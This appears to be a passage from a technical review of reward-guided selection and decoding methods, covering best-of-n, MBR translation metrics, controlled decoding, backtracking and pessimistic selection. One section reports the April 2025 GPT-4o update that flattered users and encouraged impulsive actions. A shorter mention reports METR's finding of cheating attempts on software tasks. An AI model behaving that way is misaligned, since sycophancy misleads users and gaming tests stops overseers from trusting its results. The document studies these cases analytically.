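Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied best-of-n to long answers in *WebGPT*. They trained GPT-3 models to search the web and write answers with citations to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They trained the reward models on about 16,000 human comparisons. To use compute efficiently, they chose best-of-4 for the model with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 for 13 billion and best-of-64 for 175 billion.

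| Output from the 175-billion-parameter model | Compared with | Human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | One answer from the same model | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning | One answer from the same model, before reinforcement learning | 58% |
| Best-of-64 | Answers by people using the same browser | 56% |
| Best-of-64, citations removed | Highest-voted Reddit answers | 69% |

On the Bradley-Terry scale, 68% is a lead of 0.75 points and 58% a lead of 0.32, so best-of-n gained more than twice as much as reinforcement learning from the same reward model. Combining the two gave little benefit over best-of-n alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for best-of-n's advantage. Best-of-n can visit many more websites, then choose between the results. The reward model was also trained mainly on data from imitation-trained models and best-of-n, which may have made it harder for best-of-n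 to exploit than for reinforcement learning.

If everyone ranked the answers the same way and the reward model reproduced that ranking, the best-of-64 answer would beat a fresh answer 64 times in 65, or about 98% of the time. The measured rate is much lower, at 68%. Disagreement between people and errors in the reward model both lower it, and these results don't separate the two effects.

The experiment also tests whether a model can replace human judges, which few studies do. Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on separate data, and it predicted well how often people would prefer the best-of-n answers, up to $n = 64$. They recommend using it only for output that has not been through reinforcement learning against a reward model. The synthetic studies report the strongest over-optimisation after such training.

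The labellers judged factual accuracy from the references the model supplied, and Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards choosing convincing sources over representative ones. An answer can therefore win more human comparisons without being more accurate.

### Choosing translations with a learned metric

Machine translation offers a larger test, because the field has both automatic metrics and professional human ratings for many systems. COMET and BLEURT are neural metrics trained to predict human ratings of translations, so they are effectively reward models. Older lexical metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or character sequences that a translation shares with a human reference.

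Quality estimation means scoring a translation without a reference, so a system can use a quality-estimation metric directly for best-of-n.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that does need a reference, and takes the other candidates as substitutes for it. The system returns the candidate with the highest average score against the pool:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y' \in Y} M(x, y, y')$$

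Here $x$ is the source text, $Y$ is the pool of candidates and $M(x, y, y')$ is the metric's score for $y$ when $y'$ is the reference. If eight of ten candidates put a meeting on Tuesday and two put it on Thursday, a Tuesday version will usually win because it agrees with most of the pool. This gives some protection against a single strange candidate, but not against a bias that affects every comparison, such as the metric scoring a certain style too highly.

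*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) cites four earlier studies in which human judges consistently preferred metric-guided decoding, including MBR, to alternatives such as greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. The paper also examines how much of the measured gain is real. It uses the term "metric interference" for any case where developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it.

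They ran MBR with pools of 20 candidates from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised for translation. The table shows some of the results for English to Chinese, the direction with the strongest effects.

| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 |

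Each of the two neural metrics used for selection rose when the system selected by it and fell slightly when the system selected by the other. MetricX, another neural metric, improved in both cases, while chrF dropped by about four points. A good translation can use different words from the reference, so the drop in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse. But the metrics can't all be accurate measures of how much the translations improved. In the other three language directions tested, the neural metrics all moved in the same direction.

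Pombal and colleagues then compared COMET and chrF on individual translations. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion one, both using greedy decoding, the two metrics agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of translations. When they instead switched the smaller model from greedy decoding to MBR with COMET, agreement fell to about 63%, and for about a third of translations COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. According to earlier research on ordinary systems, people would prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time with a difference of that size. Pombal and colleagues say that this conversion from score differences to human preferences can't be trusted once a metric has been used to choose the translations.

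### Metric rankings and human rankings

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs a competition that ranks systems by automatic metrics and by human evaluation. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2024) describes how professional annotators marked the errors in each system's translations across 11 language pairs. Pombal and colleagues report that one entrant, Tower-v2, which used MBR with COMET, came first on every language pair by automatic metrics but not by human evaluation. The automatic ranking used MetricX and CometKiwi, a quality-estimation metric related to COMET, rather than the version of COMET that Tower-v2 had used, so changing the metric had not removed the advantage.

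They also compared human ratings with COMET scores for individual English-to-Chinese translations. They measured how far Tower-v2 was ahead of or behind four other systems, then did the same for GPT-4, which human judges had rated best for that language pair. COMET overstated Tower-v2's quality, because its relationship with human ratings was distorted for that system in the same way as its relationship with chrF had been.

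The WMT24 organisers did not have greedy translations from Tower-v2, so the human ratings can't show whether MBR made that system better or worse. Tower-v2 and GPT-4 also differ in many ways besides decoding. The comparison is good evidence that the metric overstated the gain, but not that people would have preferred the greedy translations.

Automatic and human rankings disagreed even more in the 2025 competition. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025) warned that its automatic rankings might favour systems that used quality estimation or MBR to choose their output. In the final results, reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025), Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably below the best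 systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the human judges, finishing in the top group for 14 of the 15 pairs they assessed.

The drop in rank doesn't by itself show that Shy-hunyuan-MT was tuned to the metrics, since metric scores can be inaccurate for other reasons. Human judges still rated it the strongest entry in the category with restrictions on training, where it reached the top group for ten language pairs.

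A common response to metric interference is to evaluate with a metric that the system did not use. Pombal and colleagues tested this on all pairs of WMT24 systems that included Tower-v2, measuring how closely each metric's ranking and confidence matched those of human judges. COMET, which had been used to choose Tower-v2's translations, scored 0.828. The three other neural metrics scored 0.820 to 0.822, so switching to one of them did not improve the evaluation. The researchers' correction, MINTADJUST, uses scores from several other metrics to predict what the COMET score would have been without interference. It beat COMET by only 0.0001 across all systems and by 0.007 among the strongest ones. It reached 0.851 when its inputs were limited to metrics that use a reference translation, but that was the best of the six sets of inputs they tried.

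Another approach is to select translations using several metrics at once. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that such ensembles often improved scores even on families of metrics left out of the ensemble. This is encouraging, though metrics trained on similar data can share a bias. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that compares candidates with each other in a round-robin vote. The team reports a much higher correlation with human judgments than with standard methods, but this is not yet evidence that people prefer the resulting translations.

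### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies rarely explain what went wrong in training, so there is little public evidence about reward signals in deployed models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an exception. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

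The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

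A modest change in weights could have this effect. Suppose that flattery lowers a response's primary reward by 0.3 points and raises its user-feedback reward by 0.5. If the primary signal has a weight of 80% and user feedback 20%, flattery lowers the overall reward by 0.14 points. At 60% and 40%, flattery raises it by 0.02, so training now encourages flattery, although neither signal has become less accurate.

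In the usual checks before release, the model did generally well on OpenAI's evaluation datasets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the model because of the positive user results. The company later called this the wrong decision.

A single case like this can show that a signal taken directly from people may reward behaviour a developer doesn't want, and that a short preference test may miss the problem. It can't show how much of the sycophancy the new signal caused, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's post reports no comparison with the same update without the feedback signal. OpenAI itself calls its explanation an early assessment. The case also can't show whether output quality peaks as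 optimisation against one reward increases, because it only compares two versions of a model.

Gaming can also distort the evaluation of a finished model. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes, and METR considered neither figure robust. This example involves a task scorer, not a reward model, so it is not evidence about how reward-model quality affects output.

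### How far people confirm the peak

Stiennon and colleagues found that output quality under reinforcement learning improved and then declined when people judged it, as in the synthetic work, so the decline is not just a product of using one model to grade another. But their curve covers only one task and one early reward model, which is too little to test the formulas that Gao's group fitted or to locate the peak for a current model.

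Human judges have mostly confirmed that best-of-n sampling with a learned reward model improves output. But WebGPT used at most 64 draws, a KL divergence of only 3.2 nats, and in the synthetic studies quality often fell only after far more draws. The summary experiment went further, although its steepest decline came from optimizing ROUGE, a fixed formula that predicts human preference less well than the reward models do. The translation results show that scores can overstate an improvement, which is a different problem from output getting worse.

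A gentle decline would also be hard to detect with human judges. Suppose the share of people who prefer the best-of-n output falls from 68% at one value of $n$ to 65% at a larger one. Researchers would need about 3,900 independent judgments at each value to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The whole WebGPT project collected about 21,500 comparisons, most of them to train the reward model. The lack of a clear result from human judges for best-of-n is therefore weak evidence that no decline occurs.

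## Guiding generation with scores on unfinished text

Guided decoding scores a response while the language model is still generating it, so the system can drop a bad response after one sentence instead of completing it.

A reward model that ranks finished responses well can still guide generation badly, because guiding requires more of its scores than ranking does. The score of an unfinished response, or prefix, has to predict how the response will turn out, but ordinary reward models are trained only on finished ones. Guided decoding also uses new scores at every step, so scoring errors have many chances to affect a long response. An early mistake can be impossible to repair because the rest of the response has to continue from it.

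### What a prefix score has to predict

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, derived a rule for choosing each token. Let the value $V$ of a prefix be the average final reward if the base model writes the rest. If the aim at each step is to raise this value, minus a KL penalty for changing the next-token probabilities, the best policy samples token $z$ with probability

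$$\pi(z \mid x, y_{1:t}) \;\propto\; \pi_0(z \mid x, y_{1:t}) \cdot e^{\lambda V(x,\, y_{1:t},\, z)}$$

Here $y_{1:t}$ is the text so far, and $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts against the penalty.

In an invented example, a user asks for 17 × 24. The exact answer, 408, gets a reward of 1, a rounded answer gets 0.3, and a wrong or missing answer gets 0. The base model begins its answer in one of two ways with equal probability.

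| Opening | Value | Reward if it were the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| "About 400." | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "17 × 20 is 340, so" | 0.6 | 0 |

The model stops after "About 400." If it starts with "17 × 20 is 340, so", it reaches 408 in 60% of cases and a wrong number in the rest. With $\lambda = 5$, the rule selects the calculation opening 82% of the time. If the system instead scores each opening as a finished answer, it selects "About 400." 82% of the time, because the unfinished calculation doesn't yet contain an answer.

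If the system applies the same rule to the last step, where the scores are exact, the average reward is 0.87 with the correct values and 0.43 with the finished-answer scores, compared with 0.45 without guidance. Best-of-4 with the same reward model gets 0.83. So a reward model that scores every finished answer correctly can still make the output slightly worse when used to guide generation.

The rule is not quite optimal when the KL penalty applies to the whole response, as is usual in reinforcement learning. $V$ is calculated as if the base model will finish the response alone, but the system will keep guiding it. For the whole-response penalty, the exact weight is the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over the base model's completions, where $r$ is the final reward. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this version. This weight favours prefixes with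 some very good completions, since later guidance can steer towards those. In the example, it raises the chance of beginning with the working from 82% to 95%.

### Reward-augmented decoding

One way to get usable prefix scores is to train on prefixes. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on texts with labels for toxicity or sentiment. It learned to predict the label of the whole text from every prefix, with the loss

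$$\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - s)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

where $r_t$ is the prediction after $t$ tokens, $s$ is the label and $l$ is the length. In a 20-token text, the last prediction counts twenty times as much as the first. With squared error, the best prediction for a prefix is roughly the average label of the training texts that begin with it. This is close to the value in the ideal rule, except that it assumes the writers of the training texts will finish the response, and not the base model.

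At each step of generation, the method takes the $k$ most probable next tokens and uses the reward model to score the text with each one added. It then multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\beta\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of the steering. The reward model reads text only from left to right, so it can reuse its calculations for earlier tokens. Using GPT-2 Small to steer the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model added only about 3% to the computation needed for generation.

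To test reward-augmented decoding, Deng and Raffel sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score from an automatic classifier. The average of these highest scores was lower for reward-augmented decoding than for any other method. On toxicity and fluency together, it beat the other methods that reweight tokens and matched those that retrain the language model. It was also about as good as retraining at controlling sentiment. Deng and Raffel did not compare it with best-of-n.

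Toxicity is probably an easy case for a prefix scorer, because an insult in the fifth word makes a text toxic whatever comes next. The continuations were also very short, so errors had little time to build up.

### Controlled decoding by token and by block

Mudgal and colleagues trained prefix scorers to estimate the average final reward if the base model completes the response, using two methods. CD-FUDGE, based on an earlier method, trains the scorer to predict the final reward of responses sampled from the base model, from every prefix. CD-Q trains the scorer to match each prefix's score to the average of the scorer's own outputs one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The reward model provides the target only at the end of a response. CD-Q can therefore use existing responses that the base model didn't write.

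The token-level method uses these scores in the rule above. The blockwise method draws $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats this until the response ends. If one block covered the whole response, this would be best-of-n using the prefix scorer.

Mudgal and colleagues first used response length as the reward, which has no reward-model error. Blockwise CD-Q with six candidates produced about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. It needs fewer candidates because it makes a selection at every block. Its KL divergence is at most the number of blocks times the best-of-n formula's value for $K$ candidates. With six candidates and three blocks, this bound is 2.9 nats, the same as for best-of-50.

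The results were weaker with learned reward models. A larger language model judged whether the output was better than the base model's. Blockwise decoding improved both dialogue and summaries but did not match best-of-n on either. Token-level guidance improved little on the baselines in dialogue.

Part of the problem was how the prefix scorers were trained. On finished responses from a human preference dataset, the reward model picked the preferred response 71% of the time, compared with 63% for both prefix scorers. Mudgal and colleagues think noisy training data is the likely cause. Best-of-n used the original reward model, so its advantage comes partly from more accurate scoring. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from scoring unfinished text.

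Shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same KL divergence, as one would expect if decisions based on little text are less reliable. But blockwise decoding did as well as best-of-n when the researchers used the same dialogue scorer with a different PaLM 2 model, without retraining the scorer. The two methods also performed equally well on a DPO-trained model with four candidates each.

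### Average completions and best completions

Rashid and colleagues (2024) showed that a reward model trained only on full responses can give arbitrary scores to prefixes, because its training doesn't determine those scores. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that reward models trained to score prefixes can still give a higher score to an opening that leads to worse responses.

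PARGS, the group's earlier method, cuts both responses in a preference pair to the same length and keeps the original label. In their first example, the best response and two poor ones share an opening, and annotators compare each of the three with a mediocre response that begins differently. The shared opening wins only one of the three comparisons, so PARGS gives the mediocre response's opening a higher score.

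In the example for controlled decoding, a risky opening leads to rewards of 6 and −6 equally often, while a safe opening always leads to 4. The risky opening averages 0, so controlled decoding favors the safe one, even though only the risky one can lead to the best response.

Rashid and colleagues treat this as a defect, arguing that a value function meant to improve the base model shouldn't depend on that model. But if the base model writes the rest unaided, the safe opening is the better choice. The risky one is better only if later guidance can avoid the −6. The exact weight for a whole-response penalty accounts for this. With $\lambda = 1$, the weight is 202 for the risky opening and 55 for the safe one. With $\lambda = 0.1$, where guidance is weak, it is 1.19 for the risky opening and 1.49 for the safe one.

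FaRMA scores a prefix by its best possible completion. Training alternates between ordinary Bradley-Terry training on full responses and moving each prefix's score towards the highest score among its one-token extensions. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a prefix that leads to the best response then scores at least as high as any other. However, a prefix can also score highly because of an excellent completion that the base model would almost never write.

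The table gives average rewards, with standard errors, for 100 summaries and 50 dialogue responses. A separate reward model for full responses scored them.

| Method | How it scores unfinished text | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 1.18 ± 0.12 |
| ARGS | Ordinary reward model at every token | 1.46 ± 0.16 | 1.41 ± 0.18 |
| CARDS | Ordinary reward model, less often | 1.73 ± 0.16 | 1.92 ± 0.19 |
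| PARGS | Trained on shortened pairs | 1.56 ± 0.19 | 1.63 ± 0.17 |
| Controlled decoding | Average completion | 1.15 ± 0.16 | 1.24 ± 0.13 |
| FaRMA | Best completion | 2.05 ± 0.15 | 1.80 ± 0.18 |

FaRMA scores all possible next tokens in one call, so it took 5 minutes on each task, while ARGS, PARGS and controlled decoding took 26 to 32 minutes. The rewards for its outputs were close to those from PPO and DPO training.

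ARGS did at least as well as controlled decoding, and the differences between CARDS and FaRMA could easily be due to chance, so these results don't suggest that ordinary reward models are useless on prefixes. Rashid and colleagues did not run best-of-n because CARDS had already been shown to achieve higher rewards than best-of-n with less compute. The experiment therefore compares steering methods but does not directly test whether steering beats selecting a finished response.

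### How small errors compound

Rohatgi and colleagues call a scorer of unfinished text a process verifier. They study what happens to its errors over a long response, assuming that every score is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the exact weight.

In one of their examples, the base model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and the aim is to avoid *c*. With exact scores, guidance would produce *a* and *b* equally often. If the verifier overrates any prefix ending in *a* by 10%, token-level guidance picks *a* 52.4% of the time. This bias is barely noticeable in a string of 100 letters. In a string of 10,000, it produces about 5,240 *a*'s, while exact guidance would almost never produce more than 5,200. In general, the distance between the guided and the ideal distribution grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ for a response of $H$ tokens, until it approaches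 its maximum.

In this example every string still avoids c, so the errors distort the mix of outputs without lowering the reward. Errors do lower the reward in another example, where each token is 0 or 1 and the reward is the share of 1s. The verifier's scores are one token late, so they don't reflect the token the system is choosing. Both options always get the same score, so guidance has no effect. The output contains 50% 1s, compared with 73% under the ideal policy, although no score is wrong by more than a factor of two. Something similar could happen in mathematics if a verifier can detect a wrong step only after seeing the next one.

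Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors don't compound if the scores on unfinished text are exact for some final reward, even the wrong one. The error in the output then depends on the verifier's error but not on the length of the response. Training a scorer by ordinary regression doesn't ensure that its scores are consistent in this way.

### Backtracking

Their method, VGB, can delete tokens as well as add them. It adds a token with a weight equal to the token's base-model probability times the score of the longer prefix. It deletes the last token with a weight equal to the current prefix's score. (Half the time it stays where it is, for technical reasons.)

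With exact scores, adding and deleting are equally likely in the middle of a response, because a prefix's score equals the average score of its extensions. If the extensions score worse than the prefix, deletion becomes more likely. VGB can therefore benefit from information that arrives late. In the example with 0s and 1s, 65% of its moves after a 0 are deletions, compared with 41% after a 1.

Errors in the intermediate scores also don't bias which finished response VGB returns, and affect only how long the process takes. In the long run, the time VGB spends on a finished response is proportional to the response's base-model probability times its final weight, and the intermediate scores cancel out.

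The main guarantee requires every intermediate score to be within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ and the final reward to be exact. Ignoring logarithmic factors, VGB then needs about

$$H^2 (1+\varepsilon)^4$$

steps for its finished responses to follow the ideal distribution as closely as desired. A run may end on an unfinished response, so it can take about $H$ runs to get a finished one, for a total of about $H^3$ steps. A modification reduces this to $H^2$. That is still 40,000 steps for a 200-token response, but rejection sampling on full responses can take exponentially many.

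Backtracking does not correct errors in the final reward. If the final check accepts wrong answers, the false-positive limit on finished answers still applies.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee that doesn't require an exact final reward and assumes only that the verifier's error is bounded on average. For all but a share $\delta$ of the ideal policy's output, VGB gives each response at least $\delta/(48H(1+\varepsilon)^2)$ of its ideal probability. With $H = 100$ tokens, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this minimum is about 1/108,000 of the ideal probability. VGB can therefore still produce good responses, and best-of-n can select among them, but the guarantee is too loose to predict much about practical performance.

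The experiments are small. On the letter task with a trained verifier, VGB stayed closer to the ideal distribution than token-level guidance, and its advantage grew with length. On a task of completing balanced brackets, no setting of blockwise best-of-n or rejection sampling beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. The researchers limited the baselines to 32 candidates per block so that all methods queried the language model about equally often.

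In another experiment, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the ideal distribution of test lengths better than token-level guidance, with an error of 70 against 92 (standard errors of 8 and 7). The two methods were about equal on the types of objects in the tests and the number of distinct tests. In another task, the model generated 32-token sentences that could not contain the letter "e", and GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent.

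These benefits mostly required extra computation. The implementation also stopped as soon as it reached a finished response, which is faster but can bias the output in ways the theorem doesn't cover. None of the tasks used a reward model trained on human preferences, so it is still unknown whether backtracking would help a chatbot.

### Beam search over reasoning steps

Beam search extends several partial responses at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. This avoids relying on a single opening, but the search can't return to an opening it has dropped.

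Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested search with a process reward model on 500 MATH problems, using a PaLM 2 model. They first trained the reward model on public human labels for GPT-4's reasoning steps, but even best-of-n easily exploited that reward model, probably because PaLM 2's solutions differed from GPT-4's. They then had PaLM 2 complete solutions from each step and used the fraction of correct completions as the training target, which estimates the prefix's value under the base model.

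They divided the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the base model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On easier problems, having the model revise its own answer could work better. Harder problems were more likely to benefit from fresh attempts or from tree search with the process reward model. On the hardest problems, extra compute at generation time helped very little.

Choosing the best search method for each difficulty level gave clear gains over best-of-n at small budgets. At some points, it nearly beat best-of-n with a quarter of the compute. But this comparison doesn't count the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty.

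In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran the same beam search with two scorers. One was a process reward model called Math-Shepherd, and the other was perplexity, which measures how confident the language model is in its own text. They used 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. With a beam width of 4, the search extends each of four partial solutions with four possible next steps, then keeps the four highest-scoring of the sixteen candidates.

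| Language model | Accuracy without search | Width 4, process reward model | Width 4, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 75.1% | about the same as without search |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | 65.4% | 5.4 points lower than without search |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 51.2% | 3.9 points lower than without search |

This is good evidence that the scorer can determine whether wider search helps or hurts. It doesn't show that beam search is a better use of a process reward model than best-of-n, because the baseline was a single sample, which used far less compute. Width 4 was also the largest tested, so gains with the process reward model could reverse at larger widths.

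Dalal and colleagues explain the results with a model in which one correct candidate competes with $n-1$ wrong ones. The correct one is better by $\Delta$, and every score has independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest-scoring wrong candidate gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$ from the noise. Setting this equal to $\Delta$ gives the largest useful number of candidates:

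$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

If $\Delta$ is twice $\sigma$, the limit is about 8 candidates. If it is three times $\sigma$, the limit is 91.

Even past this limit, under the model's assumptions, selection always does better than choosing at random from the same candidates. If $\Delta = \sigma$, the formula's limit is below three candidates, but with sixteen, the highest score still belongs to the correct candidate about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. The drop with perplexity therefore probably means that perplexity's errors aren't independent of quality, for example because confident, fluent steps are sometimes more likely to be wrong.

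Larger models don't necessarily benefit from wider beams. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply for R1 and QwQ-32B with more than two beams, and levelled off or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. These results alone can't show whether the search method or the scorer is responsible.

### Image captions and a change of reward model

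*Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) applies reward guidance to image captioning. Guidance worked well, and one change of reward model made little difference. The system draws several candidates for the next sentence, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats. The score combines the output of a reward model trained to prefer captions without invented objects with a measure of how many of the objects in the image the caption mentions.

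With only the reward model that penalizes invented objects, guidance with five candidates per sentence produced fewer such objects than best-of-30. This is a much better result than controlled decoding achieved in dialogue. One likely reason is that an invented object, such as a boat, is an error as soon as the sentence is complete, so the score depends little on what comes next, while the value of a step in a proof depends much more on later steps.

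To test robustness, Mañas and colleagues replaced parts of the reward model and gave equal weight to avoiding invented objects and mentioning real ones. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5, an open image-and-text model, on the COCO image dataset.

| Reward model for invented objects | Share of mentioned objects that are invented | Share of captions or sentences with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
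| None (most probable token at each step) | 15.1% | 48.9% |
| Main version, based on PaliGemma | 5.3% | 22.5% |
| Based on PaliGemma 2 | 5.9% | 27.1% |
| Main version with 83,000 extra comparisons | 7.8% | 29.7% |
| Extra comparisons, one original dataset removed | 8.2% | 34.1% |

Changing the underlying model from PaliGemma to PaliGemma 2 raised the share of invented objects by only about half a percentage point. On AMBER, a second benchmark, the share fell slightly, from 4.4% to 4.1%. The training data mattered more. Adding the 83,000 comparisons raised the share on COCO by almost half, even though that dataset was more than twice as large as all the others combined. Every version still did much better than generation without guidance.

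The experiment doesn't establish how accurate a reward model has to be. Mañas and colleagues report accuracy only for the main version, which ranked 82% of held-out pairs correctly and 68% of pairs from a dataset it had not trained on. The PaliGemma 2 version may have been about equally accurate, in which case similar captions would be unsurprising. The researchers did not test a deliberately weakened reward model.

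## Selection rules that tolerate reward-model errors

Best-of-n always returns the response with the highest score, even if that score is likely to be an error. Other selection rules use the same scores more cautiously, which can stop output quality from falling as n grows and can sometimes raise its peak. Stopping the decline mainly helps people who don't know the best n, since anyone who does can get the peak from ordinary best-of-n. Neither improvement needs a better reward model, but both are limited by the information in the scores. Further improvement requires information from another source, such as a second reward model, agreement among the sampled answers, or some measurements of the true reward.

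### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues designed a rule called inference-time pessimism to reach the lower bound on regret that best-of-n can miss. The user chooses the number of draws $n$ and a caution parameter $\beta$. The rule has three steps:

1. Draw $n$ responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ that the scores exceed by $\beta$ on average, counting every score below the threshold as an excess of zero.
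3. Go through $n$ fresh draws, accepting each response above the threshold with probability $(\hat r - \lambda)/(R_{\max} - \lambda)$, and return the first one accepted. If the rule accepts none, it returns one more draw whatever its score.

Suppose scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 are equally common, the top of the scale is 1, and $\beta = 0.1$. The threshold is then 0.65, because the two highest scores exceed it by 0.15 and 0.35, which averages to $\beta$ over all five scores. The rule accepts every response that scores 1.0 and 43% of those that score 0.8, so 70% of its output scores 1.0 and 30% scores 0.8. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 lowers the threshold to 0.47 and lets in some responses that score 0.6. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.04 leaves only responses that score 1.0.

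With enough draws, the output follows the distribution

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y) \cdot \frac{\max(\hat r(y) - \lambda,\, 0)}{\beta}$$

This distribution maximises the average proxy reward minus $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(C_\pi - 1)$, where $C_\pi$ is the average factor by which the policy raises the probability of its own responses. A KL penalty uses the average logarithm of that factor, so it penalises a policy much less for making a rare response thousands of times more likely.

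More draws do no harm because they don't make the rule stricter. They only make the estimated threshold more precise and make it more likely that a response is accepted. For a given $\beta$, the ideal rule raises the probability of any response by a factor of at most $R_{\max}/\beta + 1$, which is 11 in the example. Under best-of-n, the maximum factor is $n$, the number of draws.

Huang and colleagues prove that once $n$ is large enough for the chosen $\beta$, regret is at most a constant times

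$$\sqrt{C \varepsilon^2} \;+\; \beta\, C \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

The term $\beta C$ is the loss from too much caution, and $\varepsilon^2/\beta$ is the loss from trusting wrong scores. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ makes all three terms equal, so the whole bound is proportional to the lower bound that applies to every algorithm. This takes about $\sqrt{C}\,R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ draws, ignoring constants and logarithms, or 80 draws for $C = 16$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $R_{\max} = 1$. No algorithm can reach the lower bound in general with far fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ draws.

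The user still has to tune $\beta$ without knowing $C$ or $\varepsilon$. In the same example, the best $\beta$ is 0.0125, which makes each term 0.2. With a $\beta$ ten times smaller, the last term is 2 and the guarantee is useless at every $n$. Quality can also fall as $n$ grows if the output at some small $n$ is better than the bound requires, though it can't become worse than the bound allows.

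In the earlier example, reward model A gives its highest scores to the worthless 1% of responses, so best-of-n peaks at an average true reward of 0.82 and then falls to zero as n grows. If A scores the worthless responses at 1, pessimism with the best $\beta$ (about 0.03) avoids this collapse and averages 0.85 with unlimited draws. With a $\beta$ of 0.0004, it averages only 0.49.

### Results on mathematics and multiple-choice questions

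Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on GSM8K, MATH, and the college mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They generated about 20,000 responses to each question and drew repeated samples from them. With OASST, an OpenAssistant reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell under best-of-n but did not fall under pessimism.

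The table shows the relative change in GSM8K accuracy compared with a single unselected response. Best-of-n used 8,192 draws, and pessimism used the best $\beta$ with the same limit on draws. ArmoRM is the largest of the four reward models tested.

| Base model | OASST, pessimism | OASST, best-of-n | ArmoRM, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.9% | −5.6% | +12.4% | +13.1% |
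| Phi-3-Small | +0.3% | −3.1% | +4.8% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | +4.2% | −12.1% | +53.2% | +63.7% |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.2% | −4.4% | +29.7% | +30.5% |

With the OASST reward model, best-of-8,192 was worse than no selection for all four base models. Pessimistic selection removed the harm, but its gains were small, and for the two Phi models they were smaller than their standard errors. Switching the reward model to ArmoRM helped far more than changing the selection rule.

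With ArmoRM, best-of-n was ahead for every base model. Most of the differences are about the size of the standard errors, but the ten-point lead with Mistral-7B is larger. The range of $\beta$ tested may have been too narrow in that case, because a small enough $\beta$ makes pessimism return only the highest-scoring responses, much as best-of-n does.

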